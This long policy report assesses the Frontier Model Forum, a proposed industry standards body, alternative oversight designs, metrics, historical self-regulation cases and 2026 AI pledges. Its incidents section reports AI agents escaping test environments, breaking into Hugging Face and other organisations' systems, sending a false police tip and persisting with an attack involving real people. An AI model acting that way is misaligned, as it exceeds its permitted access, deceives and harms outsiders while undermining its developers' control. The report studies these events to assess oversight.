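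Those doubts look reasonable. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press. In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

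The centre's weakness is a reason for SAFA to do some testing, but also a reason to worry if it does. If companies fund a large private laboratory while the public one struggles, officials will come to rely on the industry's results because they can't produce their own. It might be better for SAFA to fund tools and data that both laboratories can use, and for the government to keep a set of tests that no company has seen.

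SAFA's relationship with the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) was equally unsettled. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all belong to the FMF and could have asked it to do this work, but they probably had practical reasons not to. Meta sits on the board that makes the FMF's decisions, the FMF's small staff produces advice, and its confidential exchange of weaknesses is hard to combine with standards that outsiders should help to write. The simplest split would leave the FMF with the private warnings and technical briefs, and give SAFA the standards and accreditation. Otherwise the same company experts could be discussing the same thresholds in two places.

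One person who had been involved in the FMF's work doubted that another organisation would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new body. The FMF's missing advisory board lends some support to this doubt.

#### Its status in December 2026

SAFA still appears to be only a plan. By 4 December 2026, none of the three companies and no major news organisation had publicly confirmed a launch. The companies' own target ran into early 2027, so they were not yet late. But in July Hassabis had given an earlier date, before the end of the year, which looked very hard to meet for a body that would actually test models.

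### Other ways to check

People who think a private standards body would be too weak, too slow or too close to its funders have proposed other designs, which differ mainly in who checks the models and what happens to a model that fails.

| Design | Who checks | Who pays | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body's staff, with federal agencies and outside auditors | Mostly the industry | Nothing binding at first; later, no sale in the US |
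| Federal agency | Government staff | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The agency blocks the model |
| Licensed verifiers | Private organisations that hold a government licence | Usually the developer | The developer gets no certificate; the law decides what that costs it |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders who work inside the company | The company, a donor or a government | They warn the company, which decides what to do |
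| Cross-company testing | A competitor | Each company pays for its own tests | The competitor reports the flaw, and the developer decides what to do |

#### A federal agency that can block models

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a government agency with the legal power to stop unsafe models. He compared it with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve a new type of airliner before airlines can fly it. Axios reported that he and Hassabis now agree that Washington should regulate them, "differing mainly on who holds the authority".

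A law would bind Meta and xAI as well as the companies that support the idea. If taxpayers or compulsory fees funded the agency, a law would also remove the problem of a checker that depends financially on the companies it checks. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that developers should advise on standards but shouldn't write them alone, because they may benefit from weak oversight. It points out that developers have backed away from some of their own safety commitments over the past year.

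The objections to giving this work to a government agency are mostly about ability and politics. Government salaries make it hard to hire people whom AI companies also want. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegates much of its work to employees of the aircraft makers, and it relied heavily on Boeing's staff when it approved the 737 MAX. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. An agency that depends on the industry's experts can have some of the same weaknesses as an industry body.

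An agency could also misuse its power, for example by blocking a model because its developer had annoyed the president, or approving one because its developer was a friend. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) partly addresses this risk. It proposes a federal regulator that would set minimum standards, drawing on industry practice and independent research, and could never lower them. The regulator could use an emergency power to respond to threats the standards did not yet address, but a court would promptly review each use. Under this system, a developer in Anthropic's position last June could have taken its case to a judge.

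The rule against ever lowering a standard is probably too strict. If a regulator learns that one of its tests measures nothing useful, it should be able to drop the test.

Amodei's design was unlikely to become law in 2026 because the White House disliked formal regulation, but it might still work if adopted. In September more than 20 countries and the European Union called for binding government oversight of frontier models in place of corporate self-regulation, so other governments may try the design first.

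#### Licensed independent verifiers

Under this design the government sets the goals and licenses private organisations, often called independent verification organisations, to check whether developers meet them. Suppose the government decides that a model must not give a novice significant help with a biological weapon. One verifier might test this with a laboratory study and another with expert red teams. The government would then compare their records and withdraw the licence of a verifier that kept passing dangerous models.

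As first written, California's 2025 bill SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve such organisations. Developers that earned a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm from their models. Developers without one could still have sold their models, but would have faced a greater risk of paying damages.

Private verifiers can pay market salaries and change their methods faster than a government can rewrite a regulation. The main danger is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier, much as companies could choose lenient credit-rating agencies before 2008. To reduce this risk, a government could assign verifiers to developers at random, or collect the fees itself and pay the verifiers from a common pool. It would also need enough experts of its own to repeat some of the tests, since it could not otherwise tell a careful verifier from a lenient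 one.

SAFA's plan to accredit auditors resembles this design, except that an industry body would hand out the licences.

#### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access. OpenAI made a similar promise. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* describes both commitments.

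An evaluator who works inside the company can see things that a test before release would miss. She can watch how an agent behaves during training, read internal reports of near misses and ask an engineer what happened. If an agent got past a network filter, she could know within a day. Placing evaluators inside companies is the best answer so far to accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

An evaluator working inside an AI company is in a weak position if she finds something the company would rather ignore. The companies can limit evaluators' access and end their work, as the Associated Press points out. Federal bank regulators also keep examiners inside the largest American banks, but those examiners work for the government and the bank can't dismiss them. An AI company could get closer to that arrangement by signing a multi-year contract that lets an outside body choose the evaluators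 and allows them to tell a named government agency about a serious danger without the company's consent.

Evaluators who work closely with a company's engineers for two years may come to see problems as the engineers do, or hope for a job at the company. Regular rotation would help, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

#### Companies testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which kept them from inventing answers but also made them less useful. The legally binding agreement that the two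 companies were negotiating in autumn 2026 would formalise this kind of work.

A competitor has the staff, computing power and methods to run difficult tests straight away. It can also expose weaknesses in a developer's own tests, because a developer tends to write tests with its own models in mind. Amazon's discovery of a flaw in Fable 5 shows that rivals can find problems a developer has missed.

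But rivals that test each other's models have reasons to misreport what they find. A company might exaggerate a flaw to slow down a competitor's launch, or keep quiet about one so that the competitor does the same in return. Outsiders could not easily tell whether it had done either. The companies could send their tests and full results to a third party, such as a government testing centre, which would repeat a few of the tests. The company whose model did badly would still decide whether to release it.

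## Measuring whether the programmes work

The value of an industry body's outputs, such as briefs, grants and warnings, depends on what companies then do differently and whether less harm follows. For example, if a competitor's tests reveal a flaw in a company's model, nobody is safer until the company fixes it.

### From money to reduced harm

An evaluator can look at each of the Frontier Model Forum's three mandates at four levels:

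| | Best practice | Research | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | Cost of a workstream, including members' experts | Grants and the cost of managing them | Cost of the channel and of the people who read the warnings |
| Outputs | Briefs and reports | Tests, data and papers | Warnings sent |
| Changes in companies | A developer adds a test or tightens a threshold | A developer runs a funded test and acts on the score | A developer fixes a flaw after a warning |
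| Reduced harm | Fewer dangerous releases | Fewer dangerous abilities that nobody noticed | Fewer attacks that work on several companies' models |

The Frontier Model Forum publishes its revenue, briefs and grants, so outsiders can fill in much of the first two rows. The other two rows matter more and are much harder to fill in.

Suppose the FMF recommends in March that developers test whether their models can attack hospital networks, and by December all six members do so. They may be following the recommendation, but their own engineers helped write it and may already have been planning the test. A new law or a frightening incident could also have led all six to run it. To credit the FMF, an evaluator needs to know what the members would have done without the recommendation.

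Comparing members with non-members doesn't solve this problem, because companies choose whether to join. The FMF also admits only companies with a track record of safety. Its members should therefore look more careful than other developers even if the FMF does nothing after admitting them.

Reduced harm is even harder to measure, because the harms that concern the FMF are rare. Suppose serious incidents happen twice a year on average and a warning channel halves the rate. Even if the channel had no effect, there would be a 41% chance of seeing no more than one incident in any one year. After five years the evaluator might count five incidents where ten were expected, but chance alone would produce a count that low about 7% of the time. The models would also have changed a great deal by then. A good channel could raise the count at first, since companies that look harder for incidents find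 more.

Companies could collect better evidence with fairly little effort. On the day a warning arrives, the recipient can record whether its staff already knew about the attack and whether the attack works on its own model. If nobody knew about the attack, and it worked that day but failed a week later, the warning very probably led to the fix. Before the FMF publishes a brief with recommendations, each member could write down which tests it already plans to run.

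### A scorecard for the FMF

Evaluators would learn a lot about information sharing from the time between discovery and warning, the share of warnings that recipients act on, and the number of repeat failures across companies.

Suppose a member confirms a jailbreak on 1 March and warns the other five on 4 March. It works on models from three of those five companies, and two of the three fix it within 30 days. The time to warning is three days. The share acted on is two out of three, because the other two of the five had nothing to fix. If someone uses the jailbreak against the third company's model in May, that counts as a repeat failure.

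The scorecard below applies these indicators, and a few for the other mandates, to the FMF. "Blank" means there is no public figure, not that the figure is zero.

| Mandate | Indicator | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Member frameworks that credit an FMF brief for a change | Blank |
| Best practice | Recommendations that each member follows | Blank |
| Research | Wait between the last application deadline and the award | At least nine months in the second round |
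| Research | Developers outside the FMF that use a funded test | At least one, xAI |
| Research | Releases delayed or safeguards added because of a funded test | Blank |
| Information sharing | Specific uses of the channel that a named member has confirmed | One: OpenAI, on adversarial distillation |
| Information sharing | Time from discovery to warning | Blank |
| Information sharing | Share of warnings acted on | Blank |
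| Information sharing | Repeat failures across members | Blank |
| All three | Harm prevented | Blank |

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that OpenAI confirmed its participation in the effort against distillation, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment. This evidence is somewhat stronger than anonymous sources alone, but it confirms only one company's participation and includes no results.

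If the FMF ever reports the sharing indicators, it should define them carefully. A company could shorten its reported time to warning by waiting before it "confirms" a flaw, so the measurement should start when its staff first reproduce the attack. Because the FMF has only six members, it should publish counts as well as percentages. A rate of 50% could mean that recipients acted on one warning out of two or on 40 out of 80.

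### What Responsible Care did to pollution

Researchers have evaluated the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme much better than they have any AI industry body. American chemical plants must report their toxic releases to the government whether or not their owners belong to the programme, so outsiders can compare members with non-members. AI developers publish no comparable figures.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe a programme with ten guiding principles and six codes, containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set out what companies should do, but not how much they should achieve. One code required an "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result.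 One of the trade association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

A programme like this could still change behaviour. Executives might be embarrassed at a closed meeting if their company lagged behind the others, and engineers could teach each other cheaper ways to cut pollution. But King and Lenox also note that companies with poor records might join to hide among better ones, or adopt the codes on paper and skip the expensive work. Membership would then act as a "smoke screen" that made it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad.

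In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox published a study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. When they used a method that allows for lasting differences between plants, they found no statistically significant effect in either direction. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

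In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger set out the study's weaknesses. Companies with the hardest pollution problems may have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. The second method avoided much of that bias, but depended on the few plants whose membership status changed. Some production data were also very poor. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the ratio of new to old output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

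Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of Responsible Care from companies' reasons for joining it, they used facts about each company's other plants. For example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join, but would not directly reduce pollution at the owner's plant in Louisiana. If pollution at the Louisiana plant then fell compared with similar plants, the programme would be a likely cause.

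On average, members' plants reduced their pollution per employee no more than equivalent plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity, was 7–9% higher than it would otherwise have been. That is more than the industry's average improvement in a year, which was about 6%. The number of employees is an imperfect measure of a plant's output, but the main result held when several other measures were used.

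The uncorrected figures are very different. Between 1990 and 2000, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.6% for non-members. The trade association could have published those two numbers and claimed that its programme worked. An industry body that reports only its members' performance can wrongly credit its programme in the same way, even if its data are accurate.

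Responsible Care may have worked better on accidents. In a separate study of American chemical plants over the same years, the same two economists found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about two-thirds. This may be because an explosion damages a company's own plant and hurts its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, an AI body should find it easier to get members to protect their model weights from theft than to get them to test for dangers that would mostly harm other people.

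The programme also changed. In reply to the research, the industry said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a compulsory security programme now included third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The pollution results therefore apply to the earlier version, which had no outside checks or penalties and which the FMF most resembles.

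### Why the nuclear operators' institute is credited with more

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers from other operators, inspect each plant roughly every two years. The institute grades the plant and shows chief executives how it compares with the others. It keeps the grades confidential, but the operators' mutual insurer takes them into account when it sets premiums.

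The institute is also backed by a government regulator. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored INPO's inspectors therefore risked government intervention.

American reactors improved greatly under this system. By the institute's own account, a typical reactor in the early 1980s ran at a little over 60% of its capacity and had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2010, it ran at about 90% and usually had none.

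It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. The government tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and later changes to electricity markets gave many operators a strong financial reason to keep their reactors running. Every operator also joined the institute, which left no outsiders for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this is a common problem in concentrated industries. Still, INPO had several features that Responsible Care lacked at first, and they are plausible reasons for the difference:

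| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 | FMF, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every US nuclear operator | About 180 companies, with most of the industry's output | Six American developers |
| Peer inspection | Regular visits to every plant | None required; companies assessed themselves | None; OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models outside the FMF |
| Insurance | Premiums depend partly on the grades | Not part of the programme | No known link |
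| Regulator | Can shut a plant, and has acted on INPO's findings | Enforced pollution law, but not the codes | No US agency licenses models; some laws require reports |
| Shared performance figures | Shutdowns, output and radiation exposure | Toxic releases, reported to the government | None agreed |

Peer inspection would be the easiest of these to copy. The FMF's members already employ people who can test a frontier model, and a team drawn from several companies would have less reason to exaggerate a flaw than a single competitor would. But a Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn a great deal that could help Google take customers from OpenAI. Nuclear operators in the 1980s had less of this problem because they mostly sold electricity in separate regions.

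Insurance would be harder to arrange for AI developers than for nuclear operators. An insurer can estimate the cost of a damaged reactor, and every reactor operator needs cover. There is little data on how often AI models cause large losses, and the largest AI companies can pay for many accidents themselves. An insurer could start with narrower risks, such as an AI agent that damages a customer's systems, and charge less to developers that pass an outside inspection.

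Government backing is only partial. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could use export controls to force a model offline, but its action was not based on an industry inspection or a published safety standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. This suggests that AI companies share some of the nuclear operators' fear of being punished for each other's problems.

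### Whether AI companies keep their promises

Studies of voluntary commitments give the best available evidence on how AI companies behave. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outside red teams, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every indicator for each company. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

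The average score was 53%, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies. Protecting model weights was the weakest area, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero on it. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that can't be right, since eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7% allow an average of at most 21%.)

The six FMF members had the six highest totals, averaging 74.4% compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The FMF's influence is only one of several possible explanations for the 34-point gap.

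All six members were among the seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, so the study can't separate the effect of membership from whatever made those companies sign early. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 36.7%, but it is a poor comparison because Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in early 2024. Amazon and Meta had belonged to the FMF for only about seven months when the scoring period ended, and many of their practices probably predated their membership.

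Part of the gap also comes from the study's scoring. One indicator is whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information about risks. Seven companies passed, largely because of FMF membership, and passing is worth about 3 percentage points. A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, and large companies with policy teams tend to publish more. The gap is consistent with the FMF helping its members, but it would also appear if companies that were already careful had founded the FMF.

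Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making future commitments report what they did about each one and whether they did anything differently because of it. An industry body could ask its members the same questions every year.

#### The Seoul commitments

Companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and this promise is unusually easy to check. Eight of the 20 signatories had not published one by November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories that the paper counts, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

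*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, reducing and governing risks. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because the criteria draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best practice already in use at its competitors would score 54%, three times the median.

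That 54% is a useful target for the FMF, which could aim to bring every member up to the best practice of any member. An outsider could measure its progress by scoring the frameworks again each year. A flat score would be fairly strong evidence that the FMF's briefs were not changing the frameworks much, though a rising score would not prove that the FMF was responsible.

These scores measure what companies write down. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its own framework, and proposes that independent reviewers check. By May 2025 Anthropic and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to such reviews.

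#### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and the answers of the five that completed a survey. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

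| Company | FMF member | Grade | Score | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | 2.66 | Signed, framework published |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | 2.28 | Signed, framework published |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | 2.01 | Signed, framework published |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | 1.32 | Signed, framework published |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No | D- | 0.88 | Signed, no framework published |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | 0.87 | Not signed |
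| xAI | No | F | 0.65 | Signed, framework published |
| DeepSeek | No | F | 0.47 | Not signed |
| Mistral | No | F | 0.33 | Signed, no framework published |

FMF members score higher on the index too, averaging 2.07 against 0.64 for the others, but this doesn't show that membership caused the difference either. The index is more subjective than the White House study. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the individual grades are secret. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether its leaders and staff signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which a careful developer might reasonably refuse to sign.

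The most worrying finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. All four belong to the FMF and signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

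The FMF didn't prevent this retreat. It may have slowed it, but nobody can observe how far the companies would have gone without the FMF. The same companies did publish fuller frameworks during this period, but the Future of Life Institute connects those updates with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, which are a more obvious cause than an optional brief.

The index also covers the FMF's information-sharing agreement. In its 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute wrote that "details on implementation and use are unclear". By the 2026 edition, the FMF had reported that its members were sharing information, but not how much. The institute noted that the FMF had not said which companies had shared anything or what kinds of incident they had covered.

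### The 2026 incidents as a test case

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached computer systems outside their test environments. All four companies had signed the FMF's agreement, which covers models that act without human direction, so these incidents are a natural test of whether members warn each other.

The table gives the main dates for the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. It also includes two less typical events. In one, Anthropic's model contacted the Philadelphia police while generating and carrying out practice tasks. The other is the series of attempts on the Canadian site, which have no confirmed source.

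| Incident | Occurred | Discovered | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents probed Hugging Face | From May | Blank | September |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (the breach); 20 July (OpenAI's role) | 16 July (the breach); later in July (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic models entered three organisations' systems | From April | July, in a review of past tests | 30 July |
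| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website | 18 July | Blank | 9 October |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 persisted with an attack that involved real people | Summer | Blank | 23 October |
| Agents, possibly OpenAI's, tried to enter a Canadian government website | 28 May and 9 June | By 28 September | 28 September |

The May date comes from Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), and the dates of the July attack come from OpenAI's August technical report. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's three cases went back to April. The last three rows draw on the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

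No public account of these cases mentions a warning sent through the Frontier Model Forum's channel. On 10 September, the newest item on the Forum's news list was from February. But the channel is confidential, so members could have exchanged warnings in July without announcing them. The cell is therefore blank, since the missing record is not evidence that the channel failed.

Anthropic's earliest case happened about three months before the attack on Hugging Face. If Anthropic had spotted it at once and warned the other members, OpenAI could have checked its own test environments in May or June. But Anthropic found its cases only in July, so it had nothing to share before then. Even a perfect channel for sharing information could not have made up for this failure of detection. The scorecard should therefore also include the time from an incident to its discovery, which was roughly three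 months for Anthropic's earliest case.

OpenAI might have been able to warn others about the May activity at Hugging Face. If it knew about the activity at the time, it had almost two months to do so before the larger attack in July. Establishing when it knew would require its internal records. When OpenAI answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, before the July attack, it had no written requirement to notify any external body about serious incidents, so a decision to warn anyone would have depended on its staff's judgement.

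There is good evidence that news of one company's incident led another to act. According to MeriTalk's *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests after learning of the OpenAI case and found three incidents of its own. It published them on 30 July, ten days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. Sharing programmes are meant to prompt this kind of response. Anthropic could have heard about the case through a private warning, but OpenAI's public disclosure would have been enough to alert it.

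None of the cases in the table is clearly a repeat failure. Anthropic's three cases began before anyone could have warned it about OpenAI's, and its model contacted the Philadelphia police two days before OpenAI identified its own agents. The Mythos 5 case might be a repeat, but it is dated only to "summer", so it could have happened before or after the news from Hugging Face.

Nothing in the two July disclosures suggests a common contractor either. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation, while Anthropic's three incidents involved a third-party test environment. A warning is much more valuable when several developers use the same contractor, because one mistake in the contractor's setup could affect all of them. The contractor may also be the first to notice that two customers have the same problem, but the FMF's agreement covers only its member companies. To address this, a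 developer could require in its own contract that the contractor tell every affected customer about a failure within a day or two.

To supply the missing information, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) would need to know when a member company discovered each incident, when the other members received a warning, how many of them checked their own systems, and how many found the same problem.

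## Who can hold an industry body to account

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) could ask its members for the dates and counts missing from the public record of the 2026 incidents. Very few people outside the FMF could force it to ask or to publish the answers.

Accountability requires three powers: to demand information, to judge it and to impose a consequence. Someone with only one of them can't do much. For example, a journalist can judge the FMF's work but can't demand its board's minutes or dismiss its director.

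### Who holds these powers over the FMF

| | Information they can get | Consequence they can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Member companies | Almost anything, through their directors | Replace the director, cut the budget or leave |
| Staff | Whatever they see at work | Resign or speak out |
| Donors to the AI Safety Fund | Whatever their grant agreements require | Refuse to give more |
| Governments | Tax returns, testimony and documents under subpoena | Withdraw tax exemption, bring an antitrust case or pass a law |
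| Courts | Documents, once somebody sues | Damages, or an order to stop |
| The public | Tax returns and whatever the FMF publishes | Embarrassment |

The member companies hold all three powers, which protects them from lazy or wasteful staff. But if all six companies do too little, no director would have a reason to complain, so these powers wouldn't protect the public.

Staff know the most about an industry body's work but have little protection if they report a problem. In its first tax return, the FMF reported that it had no whistleblower policy. If an employee found that one member company had waited two months before warning the others about a jailbreak, she could complain to the board, which includes an employee of that company, or resign.

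The philanthropic donors to the AI Safety Fund can refuse to give again. The fund has little money left, so a refusal would matter only if the FMF wanted to raise more.

Governments and courts have the strongest outside powers, but mostly over matters other than the quality of safety work. The US tax authority can act if a business league serves individual companies instead of its whole industry. Antitrust enforcers and courts can act if members restrict competition. Congress can question the FMF's executive director about safety, as a House subcommittee did in June 2026, and can subpoena records. But no outsider can fine the FMF for weak briefs or late warnings.

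The Frontier Model Forum says it provides "public benefits related to AI safety and security", but the public has no formal way to dispute this.

### What outsiders can and cannot learn

American tax-exempt organisations must show their recent returns to anyone who asks, so outsiders can learn what the FMF earned, paid its director and spent on lawyers. They can also learn from its annual report who sits on the board and which researchers received grants, and from Meserole's testimony that all six member companies had joined the information-sharing agreement.

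The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) doesn't publish its board's minutes or votes, so outsiders can't see how the board makes decisions. They can't tell, for example, whether all six directors supported a policy or some opposed it.

Disagreement among experts is occasionally visible, as in the FMF's brief on reporting biological tests, but readers can't tell whether those who objected to fuller publication worked for the companies that would have had to publish.

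The FMF has never said whether it has refused an applicant or expelled a member, so outsiders can't tell why no company has joined since May 2024. For example, the FMF may have turned xAI down over its safety record, which would mean the membership criteria are stricter than they look, or xAI may never have applied, perhaps because it sees little value in joining.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since the minutes of a meeting about an unpatched jailbreak could help an attacker, but that is no reason to withhold the number of applications refused.

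### The main criticisms and what would settle them

#### Companies judge themselves

Stuart Russell, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, told the BBC in December 2026 that recent cyberattacks showed that companies could not go on deciding alone, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). He was talking about AI companies in general, but the criticism also applies to the FMF, because its members' employees write much of its advice and oversee the staff who publish it.

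The usual reply, that the companies have the expertise, explains why they have to supply information but not why they should also judge it. A company's engineers can explain a model to an outside tester without deciding whether it passed. Mark Fagan of Harvard made the point about expertise to Confino when the FMF launched, and added that a regulator's asset is its ability to "put a rule in place". He also started from the premise that nobody who walks into a policymaker's office is an altruist.

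Outsiders could settle much of this by repeating some of the companies' tests. Suppose the six members report 60 passes in a year and an independent laboratory reruns 20 of those tests, chosen at random. If it confirms 19 of the passes, self-assessment is doing little harm. If it finds that six of the 20 models should have failed, then probably at least one in seven of the 60 passes was wrong, allowing for the small sample.

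#### Large companies write rules that burden others

Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who made the cartel accusation, also objects to a few companies writing the rules for everyone else. Safety work has fixed costs, so the same rule can burden a small company far more than a large one. A $1 million laboratory study equals 0.005% of revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion, but half the budget of a start-up with $2 million.

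Developers that publish their models' weights also can't comply with a rule that requires them to shut a model down in an emergency if other people have already downloaded it.

Supporters of the FMF can reply that its briefs are optional and that small developers can use its tests without paying. Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body would also exempt models below the frontier. These are good answers while the standard is voluntary, but they become weaker once a government, an insurer or a large customer requires it.

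It would help to know what share of revenue large and small developers each spend on complying, and what happens to outsiders' objections. If small developers ask for changes to the FMF's draft jailbreak framework and the FMF rejects every request without giving reasons, Gomez will have a stronger case.

#### Voluntary bodies delay law

On the day the FMF launched, the linguist Emily Bender called the companies' reassurances an attempt to avoid regulation. Tom Wheeler made a related objection to the Hassabis plan, that a voluntary standard is only a suggestion.

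One argument for relying on industry bodies is that law is slow. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. Developers release several generations of models in that time. But industry bodies can be slow too, as the Frontier Model Forum was with its brief on AI agents and biological tools.

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI since the FMF was first planned. A voluntary body therefore doesn't stop every legislature from acting, and the strongest version of Bender's criticism is wrong.

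The criticism is more persuasive about the US federal government, which reportedly let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic act first on standards. But Donald Trump's administration might have done nothing even without an industry alternative. A bill that legislators dropped or weakened, citing an industry body, would be better evidence.

#### Whether candour needs secrecy

The FMF could test its argument that companies share more in private. For two years, it could publish the number of warnings sent each year and see whether members share less.

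Governments can also get candid information without leaving it all in a private channel. Australia has "limited use protections", which restrict how officials can use certain voluntary disclosures against the company that made them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that an Australian parliamentary committee recommended expanding them for frontier AI companies. With that change, a company could tell the government about a near miss with less fear of a penalty.

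### Three pledges from the autumn of 2026

AI companies made or supported three new sets of promises between September and December 2026. None came from the FMF, though its members took part in all of them.

| Company | FMF member | White House Accord, 29 September | Paris call, 9 November | Dumfries House Principles, 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed | Signed | Supported |
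| OpenAI | Yes | Signed | Signed | Supported |
| Google | Yes | Signed | Not signed | Supported |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not signed | Signed | Supported |
| Amazon | Yes | Not signed | Not signed | Supported |
| Meta | Yes | Signed | Not signed | Not named |
| Nvidia | No | Signed | Not signed | Supported |
| SpaceX, the owner of SpaceXAI | No | Signed | Not signed | Not named |
| Cohere, Mistral AI, Hugging Face and four others | No | Not signed | Signed | Not named |

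#### The White House Accord

The Accord is a single page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four commitments:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the team and the auditor.

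Each company therefore pays the auditor who checks it, and the auditor reports to the company's board. The four commitments don't include publishing the auditor's findings, so the public may never see them.

In December the companies agreed with the White House to hire auditors and form internal teams by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committees is weaker. The companies "will aim to" have them meet by the January date, according to CNA.

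Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that no one knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses a deadline. A company that falsely told customers it had hired an auditor might break consumer protection law, but the penalty would be for the false claim rather than for failing to have an audit.

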